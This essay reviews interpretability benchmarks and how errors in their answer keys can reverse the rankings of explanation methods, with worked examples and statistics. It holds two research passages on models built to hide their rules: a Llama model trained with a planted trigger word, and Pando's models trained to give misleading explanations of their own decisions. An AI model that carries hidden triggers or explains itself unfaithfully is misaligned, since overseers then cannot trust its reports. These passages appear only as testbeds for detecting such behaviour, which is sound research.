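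Arras and colleagues avoided altering images because an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. That is a serious problem with blacking out pixels in photographs. But a program generates CLEVR images, and it could redraw the same scene with one object in a different colour, producing another ordinary CLEVR image. If recolouring the target changed the network's answer to a colour question and recolouring the other objects didn't, the assumption that the network uses the target would have much better support.

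The benchmark shows that the best heatmaps depend on the question. Even guided backpropagation puts about four fifths of the mass it assigns to objects on the right one, which a map that ignored the question usually couldn't do in scenes with several objects. Earlier researchers had criticised this method because its maps failed tests in which they randomised a network's weights or training labels. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed those tests but do poorly on this benchmark. The two kinds of test check different things, and a method could pass either without being faithful.

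### Measuring what a missing beak changes

Most image benchmarks rely on a similar assumption. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 of them and finds that only one defines the correct explanation by intervening on the image, and that the best-scoring method differs between benchmarks.

The exception is *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), which uses 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program draws the birds, so it can also draw one without its beak. The beak's importance is the resulting fall in the network's score for the correct species.

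Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training data. When several species fitted the remaining parts, the network was trained to treat them as equally likely. If removing a part lowers the score, the drop is therefore less likely to be caused by the image being unlike the training data.

One of Hesse and colleagues' measures compares the order of importance in an explanation with the order found by removing parts. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet or eyes lowers the score by 4, 2, 1, 0.5 or 0, respectively. If an explanation swaps the beak and the wings but gets the rest right, the rank correlation is 0.9. They rescale the correlation so that a perfect order gets 1 and an unrelated order gets about 0.5, so this explanation gets 0.95.

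FunnyBirds allows for redundant evidence in another of its measures. A species might be identifiable from its beak and tail, or from its wings and feet, and an explanation that names either pair gets full marks. An explanation that names only the triangle in the house motif does not. The measure still assumes that an accurate network uses at least one sufficient set of parts, so FunnyBirds excludes birds that the network misclassifies. It also removes background objects to check whether the network depends on them.

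Redundancy remains a problem for the measure based on single parts. If the network can recognise the bird from either pair, removing only the beak or only the wings may have no effect, and all the parts would then appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this measure treats parts as if the network processed each one separately, which needn't be true. Removing parts in pairs would reveal the redundancy, and five parts give only 32 combinations to draw.

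One study tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet, a network that processes small patches of the image separately and sums the results, had the highest overall score. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. All the methods had trouble ranking parts by importance, even when they found the right areas. The order of the methods from best to worst also changed from one network to another.

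Hesse and colleagues evaluated plausibility separately. They tested ProtoPNet, a network whose explanations match patches of an image to patches from its training images. Only 510 of 1,000 matches paired patches that shared a bird part, and a person would find many of the others baffling. But if the network treats a certain beak and a certain wing as similar, then showing that match is a faithful explanation of what it computes.

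### Building the network by hand

FunnyBirds measures what a trained network uses. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) instead wrote the weights of small networks themselves, so they knew the rules, as the builders of the differentiable Atari did. They generated matching data for each network and could calculate the correct attributions for most of the networks. The checks are simple because the networks carry out their rules exactly.

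Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, a second input can cancel the first. A simplified version computes max(0, *x* − 10*c*). With *x* = 3 and *c* = 1, the output is 0, and small changes to either input don't change it, so gradients assign zero importance to both. But the cancelling input does matter, because setting *c* to 0 would raise the output to 3.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data. These are the average errors on the cancellation task, where lower is better:

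| Method | Network built by hand | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

Shapley value sampling, which tries many combinations of inputs, clearly outperforms integrated gradients on the handmade network, but the two methods do about equally well on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several units, so that fewer gradients vanish. If so, the handmade network provides correct attributions to test against but exaggerates a weakness of integrated gradients that matters less in practice.

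The exact answer key helped reveal a software error. On a network with irrelevant inputs, a widely used implementation of the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9, when it should have been close to zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to a misplaced normalisation step, and correcting it brought the error to 0. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so nobody would have noticed the problem there.

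Lee and colleagues' image experiment shows clearly that accuracy does not guarantee that a network uses the planted evidence. The network had to classify a shape on a textured background. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, DeepLIFT placed 94% of its attribution on the shape. When some shapes usually appeared on particular backgrounds, the figure fell to 52%, although average test accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the second network relied partly on the background. Swapping the backgrounds would test this directly. If they are right, an answer key that marks only the shape lowers DeepLIFT's score for faithfully showing the network's reliance on the background.

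Another test used a small Llama language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A second version was trained to follow this rule more reliably. The best method, which removes one piece of text at a time, scored 0.08 on the ordinary version and 1.00 on the more reliable one, but the ranking of the five methods was the same on both. Every method can therefore score poorly when a model follows its planted rule imperfectly, even if the benchmark ranks the methods correctly.

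### Decision rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted more complicated rules in the form of decision trees. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or policy violations. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower, and each model's tree depends on one to four of them.

Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 new inputs. They wrote the training inputs in about 1,000 different formats and tested the models in a different one, so a model couldn't pass by memorising the wording. If the fields vary independently, a model can't use an irrelevant field to predict a relevant one, so high accuracy is good evidence that it uses the right fields. In a tree with 16 equally common endings, a model that got one completely wrong would score at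 most 93.75% and fail.

Zhong and colleagues' answer key covers only which fields and thresholds determine the decision, so the test doesn't show how the model uses the fields. Checking the colour and then the price can give the same decision as checking the price and then the colour. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models contain decision trees. Training a network to contain a known circuit goes further, because it also fixes part of the mechanism.

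Some models were trained to explain their decisions correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to give a confident explanation based on entirely different fields from the ones they used. The last group's decisions are still correct, so its explanations are plausible and unfaithful by design.

Another language model then received ten of a model's decisions, in most cases together with the output of one interpretability method, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the share it predicted correctly:

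| Extra information | Models trained without explanations | With correct explanations | With misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

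Relevance patching, a method related to gradients, helped most when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, but simply asking the model worked better when the explanations were correct. The uncertainty is about ±2 percentage points, so the gain from relevance patching is clearer than the smaller gain from gradients.

Predicting decisions also requires finding thresholds, such as a price above which the answer changes, and ten examples are often too few for that. Relevance patching did much better at identifying which fields mattered, raising the F1 for the relevant fields from 62% to 78% among models without explanations.

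To find out why the other methods helped so little, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gave to the fields in the car models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the other methods they analysed. The logit lens translates a model's internal states into words, and 47% of the variation in its scores depended simply on which field was being scored. The model has to read all ten fields, so a method can detect information about the car's colour whether or not colour affects the decision.

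## How label errors change the ranking of methods

An error in an answer key doesn't cost every method the same number of points. When a label names a display copy, a method that looks for correlations will usually pick the copy and get a point, while a method that looks for causes will pick the original and lose one. The table compares the six cases with that in mind:

| Case | Who wrote the labels | How labels and variables diverge | What exposed the problem | Methods it favours |
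|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari memory maps | Researchers and hobbyists, from commented code or by matching bytes to the screen | Missing conversions, packed bytes, possible display copies | Conversion formulas, code comments, users' reports | Methods that follow the screen |
| The Atari's processor | Researchers, from what broke or what correlated | Names that hold for only a few programs | The chip's known design | Methods that report any effect, however indirect |
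| Networks trained on Atari | The AtariARI team, and researchers interpreting importance maps | The network may use a correlate or nothing at all | Altered games | Probes, and maps that highlight plausible objects |
| Othello | Researchers, from the rules of the game | Right information, unsuitable form | New labels, then edits | Nonlinear probes, which can convert between forms |
| Addition | Researchers, from the school method | The variable may not exist | Swaps on two kinds of sums | Methods that can copy a whole answer |
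| Graphs and images | Programs that plant a pattern | The network needn't use the pattern | Removed parts, hand-built networks | Methods that highlight whole objects |

The last column is partly inference, because few of these studies scored the same methods against both a faulty key and a corrected one.

*GraphFramEx*, which compared explanation methods for networks that classify nodes, provides some related evidence. On synthetic graphs, the best performer was personalised PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walk from the target node visits it. It uses the graph but ignores the trained network. Gradient-based methods, which do use the network, did better on tasks with a complex graph structure. *GraphFramEx* scored methods by how the prediction responds to the part of the graph they highlight, so synthetic graphs seem able to favour a method that ignores the network even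 when the scoring doesn't use the planted pattern.

### An invented example

The ten-label benchmark below is invented, but real programs do store one quantity twice. *HackAtari* (2024), a paper on altered Atari games, gives the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong as an example. The game stores this position in both byte 21 and byte 50, and changing byte 21 changes how the opponent plays. Someone labelling the paddle from the screen could pick either byte.

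Suppose a benchmark has ten labels, each pairing a name with a byte. In seven labels, the byte is the one the game computes with, and in the other three it is a display copy. A method receives each name and gets a point if it picks the byte paired with that name.

Method A always finds the cause. Method B picks whichever byte best follows the screen. It chooses all three display copies and finds six of the other seven bytes.

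| | Points on the seven correct labels | Points on the three display copies | Total | Total with a corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 7 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Method B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Correcting the labels lowers method B's score by three points and raises method A's by three, so A goes from two points behind B to four points ahead.

To see when this happens in general, let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. On the correct labels, A is right at rate *a* and B at rate *b*. B matches the wrong labels at rate *c*, and A never does. The scores are then

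$$\text{A}=(1-e)\,a,\qquad \text{B}=(1-e)\,b+e\,c$$

and B comes out ahead when

$$e\,c>(1-e)(a-b)$$

The left side is B's gain from the errors, and the right side is A's advantage on the correct labels. In the example, *e* is 0.3, *c* is 1 and *a* − *b* is 1/7, so the two sides are 0.3 and 0.1. B scores 0.2 higher than A, or two labels in ten.

Solving for *e* gives the share of wrong labels at which the order flips, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* + *c*). For these two methods, it is one label in eight. Smaller leads take fewer wrong labels to overturn. If B always matched the wrong labels, the order would flip at 2% wrong labels for methods 2 percentage points apart on correct labels, and at 23% for methods 30 points apart.

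B could also be an intervention method rather than one that looks for correlations. In the addition task, it could copy the whole answer when the key indicates a carry.

Other errors don't favour anyone. Suppose that the wrong labels are typing mistakes that point to unrelated bytes, and that both methods match them by luck at the same rate *r*. Each score then gains the same amount, *er*, which cancels when we subtract:

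$$\text{A}-\text{B}=(1-e)(a-b)$$

If 30% of labels are wrong and neither method matches the wrong ones, a 14-point gap between methods A and B shrinks to about 10 points, but A still leads on average. Chance can put B ahead on a single benchmark, and a smaller gap makes this more likely. If a benchmark has 100 labels, and A has a 90% chance of matching each correct label while B has an 85% chance, independently of A, then B scores higher about 12% of the time when every label is correct. This rises to about 15% when 30 labels are wrong and neither method matches them.

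So it matters less how many labels are wrong than whether the errors coincide with the mistakes one of the methods tends to make.

### Hand-drawn circuits and built-in ones

Nobody appears to have measured *e* and *c* for the Atari libraries. The closest measurements come from circuits in language models.

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out by hand which parts of a small model produce its answer. In GPT-2 small, for instance, they studied how the model picks Mary as the person who gets the apple from John, and drew a diagram of the components and connections involved, called a circuit. Other researchers have since treated such circuits as the correct answers when testing methods that find circuits automatically. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that the hand-drawn circuits don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, so there is no guarantee that the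 model uses them.

They built 86 small transformers with known circuits instead. For 85 of them, the starting point is a short program. A tool called Tracr turns the program into a transformer that carries it out exactly, but most of this transformer's weights are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second, more ordinary transformer to work the same way:

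1. They assign each component of the Tracr circuit to a component of the new network.
2. They train the new network to give the right answers.
3. They swap an assigned component's value between two runs, make the same swap in the Tracr version, and penalise the new network if the outputs differ.
4. They also swap components that have no assigned role, and penalise the network if its output changes.

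Gupta and colleagues added the fourth step to an older training method. To see why it matters, suppose a program computes 3*x* + 2, and a network adds up three components with the values 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. Only the first component has an assigned role. The network's answers are always right, and replacing the first component's value with its value from another run always gives the predicted output, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But if *x* is 1 and we replace the second component's value with its value from a run where *x* is 5, the output changes from 5 to 9, so a key that listed only the first component would be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the fourth step, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output.

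*InterpBench* then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components to keep. Earlier researchers had scored these two methods against hand-drawn circuits and found them about equally good. On these networks, ACDC was clearly better. A randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0004).

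Errors in the hand-drawn circuits may have hidden ACDC's advantage, but the new ranking could also partly reflect how the networks were made. The networks changed along with the reference circuits. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks are very small, possibly because they trained them until every swap gave the intended result. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, and so does edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient and did poorly. However, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

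Gupta and colleagues say the built-in circuits may not be entirely correct either, because replacing some components outside them with zeros affected the output. Many researchers distrust replacement with zeros, though. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each.

### Scores that need no answer key

Many researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness instead of using the answer key. They leave the circuit running, replace the signals on every other connection, and check how close the output stays to the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether this score can be used to identify the better of two circuits.

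They used two suites of tasks. The Human suite has four tasks for which researchers had drawn circuits by hand: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, completing a range of years, completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other suite has ten tasks from *InterpBench*.

The main comparisons are between circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit tends to preserve more behaviour. (*BAGEL* makes the same point about graphs, where the complete input is also a faithful explanation.) Geng and colleagues define the better circuit as the one whose answers match the intact model's more often on 100 new prompts, while the excluded connections carry signals from other prompts. For the year task, a circuit only has to output a later year. They call it a misranking when the faithfulness score, measured on a separate 100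 prompts, ranks the worse circuit higher.

They ran four methods for finding circuits 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the shares of pairs that the score misranked, with all four methods combined:

| What replaces the excluded signals | Human suite | *InterpBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average signals | 27.6% | 12.0% |
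| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

A score unrelated to quality would misrank about half of the pairs.

The rise from the first row to the last comes partly from how the comparison is set up. Geng and colleagues define the better circuit using signals from other prompts, so a faithfulness score that uses the same kind of replacement has an advantage. The table shows that the choice of replacement changes which circuit scores higher, but it can't show that replacing signals with zeros represents the mechanism less accurately.

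The first row doesn't have this problem, but many of its misrankings are small. In the Human suite, the preferred circuits agreed with the intact model 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average than the circuits they were ranked above, depending on the method that found them. Most of these tasks have 300 answers, from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so one percentage point is three answers, and some of these pairs may have been too close to rank.

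The failures were larger when Geng and colleagues built circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. On the year task, with zeros as the replacement, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs. The worse circuits in those pairs gave a valid answer about 25 percentage points less often. Changing the formula for the score didn't solve the problem. Among the circuits found automatically in the Human suite, three formulas all ranked the worse circuit higher in about 8% of comparisons.

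Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to changes in the rest of the model. They argue that these changes give a circuit's components inputs they would never receive in the intact model, which disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made the score rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

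This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. It doesn't give a better score, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute on its own. The search also allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

The study also measures how good the hand-drawn keys are, which is rarely done. On new prompts, the published circuits for names and years agree with the intact model 99.0% and 99.7% of the time, but the one for Python documentation agrees only 34% of the time. Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections, found circuits of the same size that averaged 37%. A benchmark that used the hand-drawn circuit as its key would give a perfect score to a method that returned it exactly and a lower score to Edge-SP, even though Edge-SP's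 circuits match the model slightly better. The closer match doesn't prove that Edge-SP found the mechanism, a limitation that Geng and colleagues acknowledge about their criterion in general.

Even a circuit built into a model can yield wrong labels when someone translates it into another form. *InterpBench* defines its circuits by their components, but Geng and colleagues needed lists of connections. In one task, copying the connections from the circuit's diagram gives a list of 30, but reproducing what the original circuit computes took 587 connections.

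### Scoring against every single intervention

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), published in the same month, uses flyvis, a network that models how a fruit fly sees motion. Its wiring follows a map of the connections in a real fly's brain. The network has 604 types of connection between kinds of cell, few enough that Dhawan could intervene on each one and measure how much the network's response to a moving pattern fell. Dhawan did this for two responses in ten trained copies of the network, and needed neither a drawn circuit nor a planted one.

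The result is an answer key in which nobody has to guess which connections matter. Someone still has to decide what replaces the signal on a connection, though. One option is nothing at all, and another is the connection's average signal during other films. Attribution methods make a similar choice, often without stating it. The table shows how two of them did when their choice matched the key's and when it didn't:

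| Method assumes | Key uses | Correlation, integrated gradients | Correlation, edge attribution patching | Top-20 score, integrated gradients | Top-20 score, edge attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.936 | 0.927 |
| Nothing | Average signal | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.918 | 0.933 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.947 | 0.970 |

The correlations compare the order of all 604 connections for the main response. The top-20 score is the chance that a connection with one of the 20 largest effects gets a higher attribution than one outside that group, averaged over both responses.

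A mismatched baseline makes edge attribution patching seem almost useless at estimating effects. Matching the baseline raises its correlation, averaged over both responses, from 0.13 to 0.87, which is very good. The mismatch does much less harm when the aim is only to find the most important connections, but the method with the best top-20 score still depends on the baseline. Integrated gradients leads by 0.009 when the key uses no signal as its baseline, though that lead is too small to mean much. Edge attribution patching leads by 0.023 when the key and the methods both use the average signal.

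A careless choice of baseline can also produce circuits that can't work. When Dhawan replaced signals with their average during the film being tested, the averages retained some information about that film. A search found small sets of connections, with a median of 4.5 connections, that seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the part that reports motion. In the other 13, the information about the film must have come from the averages.

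Measuring the effect of each connection separately also doesn't reveal the whole circuit, because it misses redundancy, as with the parts of the artificial birds. Dhawan ranked the connections by their measured effects, kept the top ones and removed the rest. A median of 320 connections out of 604 had to be kept before the network behaved normally.

### What the remedies cost

Testing the labels first is the most direct remedy. For Atari games, this takes little computing, and most of the work is writing down what each label predicts. A benchmark team could start with a random sample of the 308 labels that Anand and colleagues provide. If 3 out of 30 failed, the best estimate would be that 10% of the labels are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 27%.

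Even without correcting any labels, we can use this estimate to check whether label errors could reverse a ranking. Correcting one label can at most remove one correct answer from one method's score and add one to the other's, so corrections can't reverse a lead of more than twice the share of wrong labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, a lead of more than 20 percentage points is safe. At the upper end of the interval, the lead would have to exceed 53 points, so a sample of 30 can rule out a reversal only when the lead is very large.

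The tests can fail too, and a failed test may still return a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such failures. One test was meant to show whether a language model represents its decision to refuse a request in terms of moral content. It measured how far a direction in the model's state lies within a group of "moral" directions. Directions already known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, but random directions could reach 0.56. A low score for the refusal direction would have looked like a discovery, even though the test couldn't detect moral content at that point in the model.

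The remedy is to try the test first on a case where the answer is known. For Atari labels, this means testing one byte known to drive the game and another known to be a copy. Reblitz-Richardson's evidence comes from four models in one research programme, but the precaution takes little effort.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another easy check, which is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper calls the random-weights check a low bar because it removes some false discoveries but can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

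**Reporting results on the verified labels only** takes almost no extra work once the tests are done. In the invented example, A would score 7 out of 7 and B 6 out of 7, which is the right order. But A's lead now depends on a single label, because the three labels that best separated the methods are gone. It would be better to correct those three labels and keep the display copies among the possible answers as decoys. A then scores 10 and B scores 6. Verified labels may also be unrepresentative, since a position is easier to test than a timer that matters only once in a long game.

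Any ranking of methods based on a small set of labels needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits on 100 resampled versions of the same data, and also varied the settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. If a method's results vary this much, one run per method is not enough to rank the methods.

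**Building systems with known variables** removes most of the guesswork, but it takes more work and makes the systems somewhat less realistic. Maier and colleagues spent about 137 hours of active work over 29 days building their two Atari emulators, with coding agents writing large parts of them, and investigated 71 numbered bugs. An *InterpBench* network takes about one to eight hours to train on one graphics card. For graph networks, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest pattern that leads a particular network to the right answer, and using that pattern as the answer key. In the house benchmark, a triangle or a square often predicted the answer about as well as the whole house. Researchers have to repeat the search for every network, and a network may not rely on the pattern they find, even if that pattern is enough for the right answer.

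**Scoring explanation methods by whether they help fix faults** avoids the need to label internal variables. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to give an AI coding agent a deliberately broken game-playing or control agent and one explanation method. The coding agent tries to repair the broken agent, and the method's score is the repaired agent's performance.

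One of the planned faults makes an agent short-sighted. The agent moves around a grid with small treasures worth 1 point and large ones worth 10, and it discounts future rewards by a fixed factor per step. With the normal factor of 0.99, a large treasure three steps away is worth 9.7 and a small one next to the agent is worth 0.99. With a factor of 0.3, the large one is worth 0.27 and the small one 0.3, so the agent goes for the small one.

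A good coding agent might find this fault by reading the code, so Rachum and colleagues include one control with no explanation method and another in which the agent receives a description of the fault. These controls also matter because explanations don't always help. Rachum and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which no explanation method beat having no explanation, and another in which tools that had scored well by themselves often failed to help an AI investigator. But in a study where non-experts looked for a flaw in an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see its own ship, explanations raised the share who found the flaw from 57% to 90%.

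The plan has no results yet, and it would require many repair attempts, since each combination of fault and method needs several. The score would also depend on the coding agent's skill, so an accurate method could score badly because the agent couldn't use its output.

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) tests the same idea on single events. The researchers injected 15 blackouts into one game of about 1,860 steps, but only two affected the final score. The player's next few paddle moves made up for most of the others. If the answer key listed all 15, a method that correctly identified just the two that affected the score would get an F1 of 0.24. The researchers instead check whether removing the blackouts that a method ranks highest restores the normal score.

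This comparison has its own weakness, because the researchers used their proposed method's ranking to decide how many blackouts count as causes, then applied the same number to the competing methods. With 15 blackouts, they could have avoided this by replaying the game 120 times, removing each blackout alone and then each pair.
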